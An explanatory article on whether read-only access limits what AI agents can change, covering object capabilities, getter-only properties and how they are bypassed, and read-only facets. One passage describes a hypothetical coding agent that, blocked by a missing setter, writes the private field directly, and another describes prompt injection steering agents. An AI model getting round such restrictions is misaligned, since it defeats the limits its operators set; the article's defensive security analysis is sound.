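# Read-only access for AI agents: whether withholding the write method limits what an agent can change

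## Objects, permissions and AI agents that call tools

In computer security, access control determines which programs may use which files, databases and other resources, and how. Read-only access, one of its most familiar forms, lets a program read something but not alter it. AI agents, which are language models that look up records, send messages and run commands on someone's behalf, are obvious candidates for read-only access. An agent that summarises customer complaints doesn't need to edit them, so its developer might give it a way to read the complaints but no way to write to them. What can an agent restricted in this way still change?

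Withholding the write method restricts what an agent can do to one object, but a working agent can usually reach other things, such as a channel to post in and perhaps a shell or somebody's password. Whether the agent can use any of these to make changes depends on what each one gives access to and how that system behaves. Analyzing this requires some terms, most of which are decades older than language models.

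### Objects, references and capabilities

In object-oriented programming, an object combines stored information with operations, called methods, that other programs can request on it. For example, a bank account object stores a balance and has a `deposit` method for adding money and another method for reading the balance. The balance is mutable state, meaning stored information that can change while the object exists. To call a method, a program needs a reference to the object, so a payroll program that pays wages into an account must hold a reference to that particular account.

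Ordinary programming languages do not strictly control which code can reach which objects. A C++ program can turn an integer into a pointer, creating a reference that it was never given. In Java, unrelated parts of a program can affect each other through shared static variables. The object-capability model, which goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, rules out both. Objects can affect one another only by sending messages along references, and no program can forge a reference. Such a reference is called a capability, and it both identifies an object and permits its use. The closest equivalent on an ordinary computer is a Unix file descriptor, the number that a program receives when it opens a file. The number is an index into a table that the operating system keeps for that one program, so another program gains no access by learning it.

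A program may hold a capability from the start, get one by creating the object itself, or receive one in a message from a program that already has it. Miller and Shapiro summarize this in *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control, as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references joins two groups of objects, nothing in either group can create one. Plain data is different because a program has any number it can read or work out. Miller and Shapiro note that this is as true of a private key as it is of the number 3.

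A capability by itself is all or nothing, since whoever holds the reference to the account can call all of its methods. Attenuation means deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one. For example, the account's owner could instead hand out a second object that passes on requests for the balance but offers no way to withdraw money. This second object is a read-only facet, meaning an object that exposes only the read operations of another object. Miller and Shapiro model read-only access in general this way, so that read-only access to a file is ordinary access to a different object that responds only to queries.

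Most everyday software relies instead on ambient authority, the power a program has because of the account or environment it runs in, without anyone having handed it a specific reference. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, also 2003) compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Its example is the Unix function `open()`. The calling program supplies a file name but no credential, and the system grants or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under.

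### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro's central case involves two programs, Alice and Bob, and `/etc/passwd`, the file in which Unix systems list user accounts. Alice has a direct right to read the file. Bob does not, so anyone who inspected the system's access settings would conclude that Bob can't read it. But Alice can send messages to Bob, and uses them to send copies of the text. Bob can therefore read the file, with Alice as a proxy.

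In their usage, permission covers what a program may do directly to an object it holds a reference to. Authority covers every effect the program can cause, directly or through other programs. Bob has authority to read the password file but not permission to read it. His authority depends on Alice's permission to read the file, her permission to talk to him, and her practice of forwarding what she reads. If she stops forwarding, Bob loses the authority even though no permission in the system has changed.

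The distinction between permission and authority also applies to writing. In *Permity*, an August 2026 post to a mailing list on capability security, Nicol (2026) observed that the two words are nearly synonyms in ordinary English and proposed a single new word to cover both. Alan Karp, a list member, replied with an example in which one object has permission to call a second object, which updates a database whenever it is called. The first object then has the authority to make that update, even though it has no permission to access the database. Another member, Rob Meijer, gave the example of a borrowed car. The friend who borrows it can drive his pregnant wife to the hospital, as the owner intended, but can also drive it into a canal, because the owner has no technical means of preventing that.

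Karp's case is the one relevant to read-only agents. Write authority here means the set of things a program can cause to change, directly or indirectly. That set includes everything the program has direct permission to change, which is why Mark Miller insisted in the same thread that permission never exceeds authority. The set may well be larger. Taking away one write permission shrinks it only if no other path leads to the same effect, and inspecting permissions alone will not show whether such a path exists.

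Permission also depends on the level at which one describes a system. A program may combine the permissions it holds into a single new operation and offer it to others. For example, an online bank permits a customer to transfer money, but at the level of the operating system, there is only a server program with permission to write certain records. Miller and Shapiro say that permission is relative to a frame of reference, while authority is invariant. In the bank example, whether the money moves does not depend on how one divides the system into layers.

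The literature uses "authority" inconsistently. Miller, Yee and Shapiro use it for a subject's ability to access a resource, which is closer to permission in the narrow sense. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, states that communication "does not imply authority", because an agent that receives a message can still act only within its own capabilities. This is correct if authority means permission, but it is often false in the sense used in *Paradigm Regained*, since a message that reliably moves its recipient to act gives the sender authority over whatever the recipient then does. Miller compared the situation to the long period in which physicists had one muddled concept for heat and temperature, and conceded that even specialists still misstate the distinction between permission and authority. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and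 colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions for a small object-oriented calculus, where earlier work had defined the terms only informally.

### Two ways to copy a file

How much authority a program needs depends partly on how it learns which objects to work on. Miller and Shapiro show this with two Unix commands that have the same end effect. The first is

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

Here the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, passes `cp` two strings of characters. The strings are only names. To turn them into files, `cp` must look them up in the user's file system and open them itself, and since it cannot know in advance which names it will get, it must be able to read and write any file that the user can. Its least authority, the smallest amount with which it can do its job, is therefore the user's entire authority over files. The second command is

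`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

This time the shell opens `foo.txt` for reading and `bar.txt` for writing before `cat` does any work, then gives `cat` the two resulting file descriptors. `cat` reads from one and writes to the other without needing either file's name. On today's systems `cat` also runs with all the user's authority, but it doesn't need that authority for this job. If it had only the two descriptors, the copy would still succeed, and a bug or a malicious change in `cat` could damage only `bar.txt`. It could not damage `foo.txt`, because that file's descriptor permits only reading.

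Miller, Yee and Shapiro note that descriptors are not quite capabilities, because an access control list governs the socket through which one Unix process passes a descriptor to another. Even so, `cp` receives only file names and relies on ambient authority to open the files, whereas `cat` receives descriptors that both identify the files and give access to them.

### How an AI agent acts

A language model produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, does everything else that an agent does. The developer gives the harness a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of the arguments it takes. The harness sends that list to the model along with the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs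 anything on its own." The harness checks the call against any rules it has, runs it, and adds the result to the conversation as text. The model then reads the longer conversation and produces its next output, and the cycle repeats until it produces a final answer.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a real example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model calls a tool named `shell` with the command `cat README.md` and a working directory. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the next prompt as a string. Bolin notes that the agent's output is not limited to its final message to the user, because later calls can edit files. He also notes that the sandbox Codex describes to the model, which limits file and network access, covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools from outside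 servers must enforce their own limits.

That command gives `cat` a file name rather than an open file, so `cat` has to look up the name and open the file itself, as `cp` does. The tool is also a general shell, so although this call only read a file, another call to the same tool could delete it unless the sandbox or some other check prevented that.

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) argue in *Authority Is Not a String* that coding agents can often act on a resource within their sandbox just by naming it, because the model chooses the names while the harness holds the user's privileges. Suresh and Gao describe the same weakness as the merging of two decisions, selecting an action and authorizing it. The agent picks its tool calls while using credentials that often stay valid for a whole session, so there is no new check on whether the user would want each call.

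The merging matters because the material agents read, such as emails and web pages, can contain prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that models are vulnerable to this because they do not inherently distinguish instructions from data.

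An injection of this kind steers an agent that already has permissions, without adding any. Suresh and Gao point out that it can steer the agent without having to get past any authorization check.

Strictly speaking, a model holds no references. When people say that an agent holds a reference to a database, they mean that its harness can reach the database and will carry out certain calls on it when the model outputs a request for them.

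### A support agent and a refund bot

Suppose a company runs two agents. Agent A, a support agent, reads customers' tickets and posts summaries to an internal channel S. The tickets sit in a ticket store T, which A can reach only through a read-only facet F. Agent B, a refund bot, reads S and pays customers from an account R. The references are as follows.

| Holder | Holds a reference to | What the reference permits |
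|---|---|---|
| Support agent A | facet F | reading tickets |
| Support agent A | channel S | posting messages |
| Facet F | ticket store T | every operation T offers |
| Refund bot B | channel S | reading messages |
| Refund bot B | account R | making payments |

A holds no reference to T, to B or to R. B holds none to A, F or T.

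## What leaving out a setter guarantees

The support agent reaches the ticket store through a facet, which is a separate object. Programmers often use a simpler way to make an object read-only, which is to leave the write method out of the object's own class.

An object keeps its data in variables called fields. A getter is a method that returns a field's value, and a setter is a method that assigns a new one. Java programmers write these as ordinary methods, such as `getStatus()` and `setStatus()`. C# and Python also have properties, which code uses like fields, but reading a property runs a getter and assigning to it runs a setter. A C# textbook from Kansas State University recommends properties over public fields because programmers can later change how a property's getter and setter work without breaking code that uses the property.

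### A property with a getter only

A property can have a getter without a setter. The Python class below describes a support ticket. Each `@property` line turns the function beneath it into a getter, and neither property has a setter.

```python
class Ticket:
    def __init__(self, status, tags):
        self._status = status
        self._tags = tags

    @property
    def status(self):
        return self._status

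    @property
    def tags(self):
        return self._tags

t = Ticket("open", ["billing"])
t.status               # "open"
t.status = "closed"    # AttributeError
```

The last line fails with the message `property 'status' of 'Ticket' object has no setter`. The Python documentation's *Descriptor Guide* explains why. A property is an object stored on the class, with a place for a getter function and another for a setter function. When a program assigns to `t.status`, Python calls the property's `__set__` method, which raises an error if there is no setter function. The program can't get around this by creating a `status` variable on one ticket, because the property takes precedence over the ticket's own variables.

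The C# compiler catches the same mistake earlier, before the program runs. Microsoft's *Compiler error CS0200* documents the error message that the property "cannot be assigned to -- it is read only".

In both languages, leaving out the setter guarantees only that code holding a reference to the ticket cannot assign a new value to `status` through the `status` property. That code can still do everything else it could do before, and the value can change in at least five other ways.

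### Five ways around a missing setter

#### Editing what the getter returns

The `tags` property returns a list, and a list has methods of its own.

```python
t.tags = []                # AttributeError
t.tags.append("urgent")    # works
```

On the second line, Python calls the getter, which returns a reference to the same list that the ticket holds, and then calls `append` on that list. The missing setter makes no difference because `append` changes the list without assigning anything to the property. `t.tags += ["urgent"]` also adds the tag to the existing list. Python then raises an error when it tries to assign the list back to the property, but the tag stays in the list.

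Microsoft's *Property Design* guidelines warn that a caller without a setter can't replace a collection but can still modify its elements. This warning is easy to overlook. *Mutable Properties of Immutable Objects*, a blog post on programming for Apple's systems, notes that a book about good design patterns included a read-only property that returned an editable dictionary.

In 1997 the same mistake opened a security hole in Java. Java ran applets, small programs included in web pages, under tight restrictions, which it lifted for applets that carried a trusted signature. Every class had an array of its signers, and a method called `getSigners()` returned the array itself rather than a copy, so an applet could edit its own list of signers. According to *The Magic Coat*, a section of Gary McGraw and Edward Felten's *Securing Java* (1999), the attacker didn't have to guess whom the system trusted,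 because Java supplied a list of all the signers it knew. The applet could try them one by one until it gained the privileges it wanted.

The flaw affected version 1.1.1 of Sun's Java Development Kit (JDK) and Sun's HotJava browser, according to a Princeton notice that Aleph One forwarded to a security mailing list (*JDK 1.1.1 & HotJava 1.0 vulnerability*, 1997). Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers were safe because they did not support that kind of signing. Sun fixed the problem in the next release by returning a copy of the array. Racordon and Buchs (2019) note in *Explicit and Controllable Assignment Semantics* that Java's standard protections would not have helped. The field was already private, and the keyword `final` would only have stopped the class from replacing the array with a different one. They also note that copying large structures can use substantial computing resources.

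#### Calling another method

A class without a setter may have other methods that write to the same field. Suppose that `Ticket` also contains this:

```python
    def close(self):
        self._status = "closed"
```

Anyone who holds a ticket can now change its status by calling `t.close()`. The author may well have intended this, because leaving out the setter and adding `close()` lets callers close a ticket without letting them set its status to an arbitrary value. C# has a notation, `private set`, for a property that only the class's own code may assign to. But a reader can't tell from the missing setter whether callers can change the value, and has to check every other method to find out.

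Getters can write too. The *Descriptor Guide* includes a spreadsheet cell that recalculates itself each time a program reads its value. Lippert (2014) advises in *When should I write a property?* that a getter should not change the object's state, except perhaps to save a result for later, but a getter-only property does not enforce this advice.

#### Holding another reference

The value can also change without any action by the code that reads it.

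```python
labels = ["billing"]
t = Ticket("open", labels)
labels.append("urgent")
t.tags                     # ["billing", "urgent"]
```

The ticket holds a reference to the list it received, but the code that created the list still has its own reference and can use it to add a tag. Returning a copy from the getter, the fix for the Java hole, would not prevent this because each new copy would contain the added tag. The constructor would have to copy the list as well. Only code that has the other reference can make this change, so a program that only reads the ticket gains no new way to change it. But that program can't assume that what it read a moment ago is still true.

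#### Casting back to the full class

In Java and C#, programmers often hide setters behind an interface, a type that lists some of the methods a class provides. Take a class `Point2D` that has getters and setters for two coordinates and implements an interface listing only the getters:

```java
interface ImmutablePoint2D {
    int getX();
    int getY();
}

void move(ImmutablePoint2D p) {
    p.setX(42);                // compile error
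    ((Point2D) p).setX(42);    // legal
}
```

The compiler rejects the first call because the interface has no `setX` method. The second call begins with a cast, an instruction to treat `p` as a `Point2D`. Java checks the object's actual class when the program runs and allows the cast because the object is a `Point2D`. With the first call deleted, the method compiles and moves the point.

The interface limited which methods the compiler would accept on variables of its type, but the object kept its setters, so the point was still mutable despite the interface's name. If `p` referred to a separate read-only facet, the cast would fail, because a cast cannot turn one object into another.

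#### Reaching the private field

The getters in the `Ticket` class read from fields whose names start with an underscore. Other code can write to those fields directly:

```python
t._status = "closed"       # works
```

The underscore marks the field as internal by convention, but Python doesn't enforce this. If a field's name starts with two underscores, Python changes the name, so `__status` becomes `_Ticket__status`, but a program can still reach the field by using the longer name. The Python documentation's *Classes* chapter describes this renaming as "designed mostly to avoid accidents" and adds that extensions written in C can hide data completely. The example class `Immutable` in the *Descriptor Guide* has getter-only properties and blocks the creation of new attributes, but a program can still assign to the underlying `_dept` field.

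Java is stricter, and its compiler rejects any attempt to use a private field from outside the class. But Java also has reflection, a set of functions with which a running program can inspect and manipulate classes. Reflection can even rewrite a field that the programmer has declared `final`, which is supposed to receive a value only once. In this example, `Ticket` is a Java class with a final field called `status`:

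```java
Field f = Ticket.class.getDeclaredField("status");
f.setAccessible(true);
f.set(t, "closed");
```

In *JEP 500*, a proposal to change this behaviour, Pressler and Buckley (2025) concede that final fields are in reality as mutable as any others. Java's developers allowed this in JDK 5 so that libraries could rebuild objects from stored data, a decision Pressler and Buckley now consider poor. Since JDK 26, Java has by default printed a warning when code rewrites a final field this way, but the change still goes through. A future release will throw an exception instead. Inside Java's *Quality Outreach Heads-up* (2026) notes that some newer features, such as record classes, already block such changes.

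Even then, whoever starts the program will be able to allow the changes again with a command-line option. The new rule also covers only final fields, so it doesn't protect an ordinary private field that has a getter but no setter. Java can, however, prevent code in one module (a named group of packages) from using reflection on private fields in another.

### Three kinds of immutability

Programmers use "read-only" and "immutable" for several guarantees. Racordon and Buchs distinguish three of them, which apply to a field, a reference and the object itself. They refer readers to *Immutability* (2013), by Potanin, Östlund, Zibin and Ernst, for a fuller discussion. Java's `final` is an example of the field guarantee. *The Fearless Journey* (2024) describes a type system that provides the other two through programmers' labels on references. Code cannot use a `read` reference to change an object,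 while an `imm` reference always points to an object that no code can change.

| Guarantee | What it prevents | What can still happen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reassign the field | the field comes to refer to a different object | the object it refers to changes | `final` |
| Nobody can mutate through the reference | code changes the object through this reference | code changes the object through another reference | `read` |
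| Nobody can mutate the object | code changes the object through any reference | a field comes to refer to a different object | `imm` |

The ticket shows that a guarantee about a field is separate from a guarantee about the object it refers to. Python strings are immutable, but a caller still sees the status change because `close()` makes the `_status` field refer to a different string instead of "open". The `_tags` field keeps referring to the same list while the list's contents change.

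Object immutability can also be shallow or deep. Shallow immutability covers only an object's own fields, which may still refer to a list that anyone can edit. Deep immutability extends to everything the object refers to and requires more support from the language.

A property with a getter and no setter provides none of these guarantees. It is most like a `final` field, but even an object's own methods can't reassign a `final` field, whereas `close()` can reassign `_status` any number of times.

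Programmers get this wrong in practice. *PLIERS* (2019), a paper on testing programming languages with users, describes a study of Glacier, a Java extension that lets programmers declare a class deeply immutable. Participants who had to rely on `final` said they had completed 18 tasks, but only seven of the solutions were correct. The numbers are small, and the participants were at least trying to make things immutable.

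### What the practice is for

Getter-only properties are still worth having, mostly because they prevent mistakes. Microsoft's guidelines recommend them wherever a caller shouldn't be able to change a property's value. Jay Miller, in *.NET Tip*, describes giving the rest of an application a read-only interface to GPS locations. Code that tried to assign a new speed to a location no longer compiled, so he could stop worrying that other layers would change locations by accident.

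Leaving out a setter is useful in a large program with many authors. A programmer who assigns to the wrong property gets an error that points to the exact line, and one who reads the class years later can see that its author didn't want callers to set the value. Pressler and Buckley make a similar argument for enforcing `final`, since programmers who check whether a program is correct often depend on knowing that distant code can't reassign a field.

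Two of the five routes require a cast or a leading underscore, which nobody writes by accident and which are easy to spot in code review. But `t.tags.append("urgent")` looks like any other line of Python, and a careful colleague might write it without realising that it changes the ticket. Among cooperating programmers, then, a missing setter protects numbers and strings fairly well, but it protects lists and other collections poorly unless the class copies them both when it receives them and when it returns them.

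Leaving out the setter removes only one of the ways that code can deliberately change a ticket. Code that holds a reference to the ticket can still call any other method the ticket offers, and in Python it can also write to the fields. The 1997 attack needed only one getter that returned the wrong thing. To prevent deliberate changes, whoever writes the class would have to find and close every route, including those the language itself provides.

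Code doesn't have to be hostile to bypass a missing setter. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to close a ticket, and the agent can run Python in the same process that holds the `Ticket` object. It tries `t.status = "closed"`, and the harness returns an error about the missing setter. The agent might reasonably take this for a bug, read the class's source and try `t._status = "closed"`. An agent that can only send tool calls can't do this, because it can't run its own code on the ticket object.

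## How a read-only facet works

A read-only facet, unlike a missing setter, keeps the program that should only read from ever getting a reference to the original object. Morris (1973) suggested this technique in *Protection in Programming Languages*, giving someone read-only access to an object by making the object local to a procedure and handing over the procedure instead.

### Two functions and one variable

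Agoric's *Access Control with Objects*, a tutorial for people who write blockchain programs in JavaScript, contains a very small facet. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```js
const start = () => {
  let value = 'Hello';
  const get = () => value;
  const set = v => { value = v; };
  return {
    publicFacet: harden({ get }),
    creatorFacet: harden({ get, set }),
  };
};
```

Each call to `start` creates a new variable, `value`, and two functions that use it. A function combined with the surrounding variables it uses is a closure. Because `get` and `set` are closures over the same variable, `value` continues to exist after `start` has finished, and whatever `set` stores there, `get` will return. `start` then builds two objects. One has only the `get` method, and the other has both. (`harden` stops anyone from altering the objects themselves.)

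The program's creator receives `creatorFacet`, and everyone else receives `publicFacet`. In Agoric's test, calling `set` on the public facet fails with a "no method" error. The test then stores 2 through the creator facet, and calling `get` on the public facet returns 2. Anyone holding the public facet therefore sees the current value, not a copy made when they received the facet.

`set` doesn't check who is calling, so any program with a reference to `creatorFacet` can write, and the creator has to be careful about passing it on. Agoric's *Hardened JavaScript* describes a larger pair built the same way. Most of Agoric's system can look up names through a read-only object, `agoricNames`, but only a few parts hold `agoricNamesAdmin`, which can change the entries.

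### Why the reader cannot name the writer

Suppose a program holds only the public facet, under the name `p`. It can call `p.get()` to read the current value, but `p.set` is `undefined` because `p` has no such property. Writing `value = 'Goodbye'` would not change the value either, because JavaScript looks up a name according to where the code appears in the program text, and this code is outside `start`. The assignment would affect some other variable called `value`, or fail. The function `set` still exists in memory, but the program has no expression that evaluates to it.

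Leonard (2023) gives an example with two variables, `x` and `y`, in which a function `f` receives only `x`. A programmer can be sure that `f` won't change `y` without knowing how `f` works, provided the language has no backdoor such as OCaml's `Obj.magic`.

A reviewer can check a facet by reading the code that creates it, without reading the code that uses it. Morris calls an object local to a region of program text if only expressions in that region ever have the object as their value. The object can escape in three ways: code in the region passes it to an outside procedure, returns it to an outside caller, or assigns it to a variable that isn't local. Morris pointed out that no set of rules can settle every case, but `start` is short enough to check by eye, and `set` leaves `start` only as part of `creatorFacet`.

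The facet itself is less restricted than its holder. In the programming language E, each assignable variable is a separate object called a Slot, with one method for reading and another for writing. In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) builds two counters that share a Slot, one of which can only count up and the other only down. The Slot would accept any number from either counter, so each is limited only by its own code. Similarly, the support agent's facet F has permission to use every operation of the ticket store T. The agent can't write through F because F's code contains no call that writes.

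### Forged references and exposed private state

A facet's protection rests on four conditions:

- Programs cannot forge references.
- Programs cannot inspect or alter another object's private state.
- Programs share no global state that they can change.
- The facet never hands out the underlying object.

The object-capability model, as Miller and Shapiro define it, guarantees the first three. The last depends on how programmers write the facet and the object behind it.

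If a program can forge references, hiding the writer is pointless, since the program can work out where `value` sits in memory and write there. C++ allows this. Java code can't do it directly, but it can call native methods, which are written in another language and can do anything to memory. *Joe-E*, by Mettler, Wagner and Close, describes a subset of Java meant to meet the conditions for object capabilities. The Joe-E verifier, a program that checks source code, rejects any code that defines a native method.

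Perl fails the condition on private state. MetaCPAN's *Class::Facet* documents a module for building facets, including a read-only one. Each facet is an ordinary Perl hash, a table of named values, and the original object is stored in it under the name `delegate`. Perl lets any code look inside a hash:

```perl
$facet->get_this;                     # allowed
$facet->set_this("x");                # error
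$facet->{delegate}->set_this("x");    # works
```

The module's author answers the question of how secure it is with "In itself, not much", and recommends it for catching mistakes in well-meaning code, which is also the main use of a missing setter. Python closures have a similar weakness, because other code can use any function's `__closure__` attribute to read and replace the variables the function captured.

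In Java, code can use reflection to get around a class's restrictions. Mettler and colleagues give the example of a log class with one private text buffer and one method, which appends to it. Any code that holds the log could use reflection to get the buffer and delete entries, so a reviewer would have to read the entire application to be sure that nobody can delete one. Joe-E removes the function that turns off Java's access checks, so the reviewer only has to read the class.

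Joe-E removes some Java features that look harmless, such as the ability to define your own `finalize()` method. Java's garbage collector, which reclaims memory from unused objects, calls this method on an object before discarding it. Mettler and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit it using a class whose constructor rejects even numbers. The attacker writes a subclass that passes an even number to the constructor, lets the constructor fail, and then uses `finalize()` to keep a reference to the half-built object, which is an "odd" integer equal to zero.

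### Shared global state

If someone stores the creator's facet in a global variable, every program can use it to write. Joe-E prevents this by requiring that global fields never change and hold only deeply immutable objects.

JavaScript has a less obvious problem. Van Cutsem, in *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps*, a lecture for developers, notes that the language already has unforgeable references and private local variables, but leaves it to the application to remove shared mutable state. Much of that state consists of JavaScript's own built-in functions. His example is a message log:

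```js
const makeLog = () => {
  const messages = [];
  const write = m => { messages.push(m); };
  const read = () => [...messages];
  return harden({ read, write });
};
```

Suppose a program receives only `read`, which returns a copy of the messages. In ordinary JavaScript, all arrays in the same environment share one `push` function, and any program there can replace it:

```js
let stolen;
Array.prototype.push = function (m) {
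  stolen = this;
  this[this.length] = m;
};
```

The next time another program writes to the log, `write` calls the replacement with `this` set to the private array. The replacement adds the message as usual, so the log still appears to work normally. But the reader now has the array itself and can delete everything with `stolen.length = 0`. In Van Cutsem's version of the attack, the replacement throws new messages away instead.

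Agoric uses Hardened JavaScript, a restricted form of the language that blocks the attack by freezing the built-in objects. It can also run each module in a compartment, which has no functions for using files or the network unless someone supplies them.

The facet has to be frozen too, or one reader could replace its `get` method and deceive the others. JavaScript's `Object.freeze` isn't enough, because it freezes an object's properties but not the functions they refer to, which are objects that a program can also alter. `harden` freezes those functions as well. According to npm's page for the package that provides `harden`, other programs can't tamper with a hardened object's surface, though they can still read its data and call its functions. Variables that closures capture, such as `value`, are not part of that surface and aren't frozen, so `set` still works.

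### When the original object gets out

Even in a language that meets all the conditions above, a facet can still fail if one of its methods returns the object it is supposed to protect. Stefan and Mitchell, in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, point out that a forwarder that passes on only `read` messages gives no protection if the target returns a reference to itself in response to one.

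This happens easily. Many libraries have methods that return the object they belong to, so that programmers can chain several calls on one line. Suppose the ticket store has a `print()` method that prints all the tickets and returns the store. Printing looks safe, so the facet's author includes it. The reader can then close a ticket with `F.print().close(17)`.

Agoric's example is also vulnerable if the creator is careless, because `set` accepts anything. After `creatorFacet.set(creatorFacet)`, the variable holds the writer, and anyone with the public facet can call `publicFacet.get().set('Goodbye')`. (A value that is a list causes a milder version of the problem, since the reader can edit the list.)

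A reference to the store can also escape through an error, a route that is not among Morris's three. When a Java method throws an exception, the exception travels up through the calling methods until one of them catches it, and it can carry a reference to any object. If the store threw an exception containing a reference to itself, a facet that merely forwarded calls would let the exception through to the reader. Joe-E prevents this by requiring all exceptions to be immutable.

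### Listing what the facet allows

There are two obvious ways to write the facet for the ticket store. One forwards every call except `close` and `delete`, and the other forwards only `read` and `search`. The two behave identically when first written.

The two facets behave differently when the store gains a new method. If a programmer later adds a `merge` method, which combines two tickets into one, the facet that blocks `close` and `delete` forwards it immediately, even though nobody decided that the support agent should be able to merge tickets. With the facet that forwards only listed methods, a call to `merge` fails until somebody adds it to the list. C2 Wiki's *Facet Pattern* gives it as a design rule that methods added to the original should not appear on the facet by default.

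A short function can build such a facet from a list of names:

```js
const facetOf = (target, names) =>
  harden(Object.fromEntries(
    names.map(n => [n, (...args) => target[n](...args)])
  ));

const F = facetOf(store, ['read', 'search']);
```

Spritely Institute's *Facet* documents a ready-made version for the programming library Goblins. It likewise takes an object and a list of permitted methods. Listing the permitted methods also makes mistakes easier to find, because readers will complain if a method they need is missing and their program stops working, though they won't complain about a method that shouldn't be there.

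A list of method names doesn't show what the methods do. If `read` also marks the ticket as seen, an agent with the read-only facet can make that change. Somebody has to judge each method, which is hard to do well when there are many. Joe-E's verifier lets programs use only approved parts of Java's standard library, so Mettler and colleagues had to review the library method by method. They excluded `getParentFile()`, for example, because a program with access to one file could have used it to reach the root directory and, from there, the whole disk. They consider this process a substantial weakness of their approach, noting that a security review of an earlier project had found several unsafe methods on that project's approved list.

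Any program that holds an object can wrap it in a facet before passing it on, but Mettler and colleagues observe that the extra work discourages people from doing so. They advise programmers to include useful facets in the classes they write. Their example is a queue with an `enqueuer()` method, which returns an object that can add items but can't remove them. Van Cutsem has `makeLog` return a `reader` object and a `writer` object. If a programmer later wants both objects to expose the log's size, one change inside `makeLog` is enough.

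### Access that can end: the caretaker

An ordinary capability lasts as long as its holder keeps it. A caretaker, which David Redell described in 1974, is a forwarding object that its creator can switch off. It combines easily with a read-only facet:

```js
const makeRevocableReader = target => {
  let enabled = true;
  const reader = harden({
    get: () => {
      if (!enabled) throw Error('disabled');
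      return target.get();
    },
  });
  const gate = harden({
    disable: () => { enabled = false; },
  });
  return harden({ reader, gate });
};
```

The owner hands out `reader` and keeps `gate`. Calls to `reader.get()` work until the owner calls `gate.disable()`, and after that they all fail. `reader` and `gate` are again two closures over one variable, `enabled`, which only the gate can change. Revocation stops future reads, but the holder keeps whatever it has already read.

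Several researchers have claimed that capability systems can't support revocation at all. Miller and Shapiro attribute this claim to looking only at permissions. The reader's holder never had permission to use the target, and it keeps its permission to call `reader`. Revocation removes its authority. They add that a security officer who asks for everyone with permission to use a compromised object will get an incomplete answer, because the list omits anyone who reaches the object through a caretaker. In the support company, a list of everything that holds a reference to the ticket store would include the facet F but not agent A.

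A caretaker fails, like any facet, if the target hands out direct references to itself. It can also fail when its parts run on different machines. Stefan and Mitchell found that some capability patterns are secure in a single program but not in a distributed system, and they attacked the revocable forwarder in a distributed subset of E. When several messages can be in transit at once, the owner may disable access after the forwarder checks `enabled` but before it sends the message on.

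### One-way communication: the data diode

Neither of Agoric's facets is write-only. Splitting the two operations completely produces a data diode, through which information can flow in only one direction. Miller and Shapiro built one to answer a long-standing claim that capability systems couldn't enforce a military rule, under which people with secret clearance may send information to people with top secret clearance but may receive none back. Their version is in E, and a JavaScript equivalent would be:

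```js
let diode = 0;
const diodeWriter = harden({
  write: n => {
    if (!Number.isInteger(n)) throw Error('integers only');
    diode = n;
  },
});
const diodeReader = harden({ read: () => diode });
```

A program called Q, with secret clearance, receives `diodeWriter`, and another called Bond, with top secret clearance, receives `diodeReader`. Q can't read back the number it has written.

Without the check for integers, Q could write a reference to one of its own objects. Bond could then read the reference and send secrets to Q by calling that object's methods. An integer carries information but gives no access to any object, so Bond cannot use it to send anything to Q. A diagram of who holds references to what is the same with or without the check, so one has to read the diode's code to know whether the check is there.

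The diode also has to be the only connection between Q and Bond. In Miller and Shapiro's example, a customer named Cassie ensures this by starting both programs herself, from code that comes with no references, and supplying every reference they get. She couldn't ensure it for programs already running, because she wouldn't know what else they were connected to. Miller and Shapiro leave aside covert channels, such as signalling through the timing of events.

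Q has permission to call `diodeWriter` and no permission to call Bond, but it has authority to send Bond integers.

### A missing setter and a read-only facet compared

Whether an object lacks a setter or is behind a facet, someone else can still change it. The main difference is that a facet keeps the object itself from the reader, so the protection depends on the language and the facet's code. If the object only lacks a setter, the reader has the mutable object, and the protection depends on the reader not using other routes to the data.

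| | Missing setter | Read-only facet |
|---|---|---|
| Where the restriction sits | in the object's own class, which lacks one method | in a separate object between the reader and the original |
| Whom it restrains | everyone who uses the property, including the object's owner, but only from assigning to it | programs that hold the facet and have no other route to the original |
| What the holder's reference designates | the mutable object itself | the facet |
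| Whether others can still write | yes, through other methods, the private field or another reference to the same data | yes, through the original object or a facet that can write |
| What it assumes | callers don't try to get around it, and the class copies any lists it receives or returns | references are unforgeable, private state is hidden, programs share no mutable global state, and the original never gets out |

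## Making read-only access cover nested objects

The facet F forwards only `read` and `search` to the ticket store T, but `read` returns a ticket, and nothing makes the ticket read-only. Suppose its `getComments()` method returns the array in which it keeps its comments, just as the `tags` property of the Python ticket returned the ticket's own list:

```js
const ticket = F.read(17);
ticket.getComments().push('Resolved by phone');
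```

The second line adds a comment to the real ticket, even though T itself never got out.

The author could write another facet for tickets and a third for comment lists. This works only if somebody notices every object that any read method can return, including objects that programmers add later. The author really wants transitive read-only access, which covers the first object and every object reached through it. Operating system designers faced this problem in the 1970s, because files and directories also consist of linked objects.

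### Hydra's modify right

*Protection in the Hydra Operating System* (Cohen and Jefferson, 1975) describes Hydra, an operating system developed at Carnegie-Mellon University. Every Hydra object has a part that holds data and a list that holds capabilities for other objects. A capability consists of an object's name and 24 bits, each of which grants or withholds one right. Programs act on objects by calling the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, and each kernel call requires a particular right. For example, `Putdata` writes data into an object and requires the put right. `Load` copies a capability out of an object's list so that the program can use it, and requires the load right.

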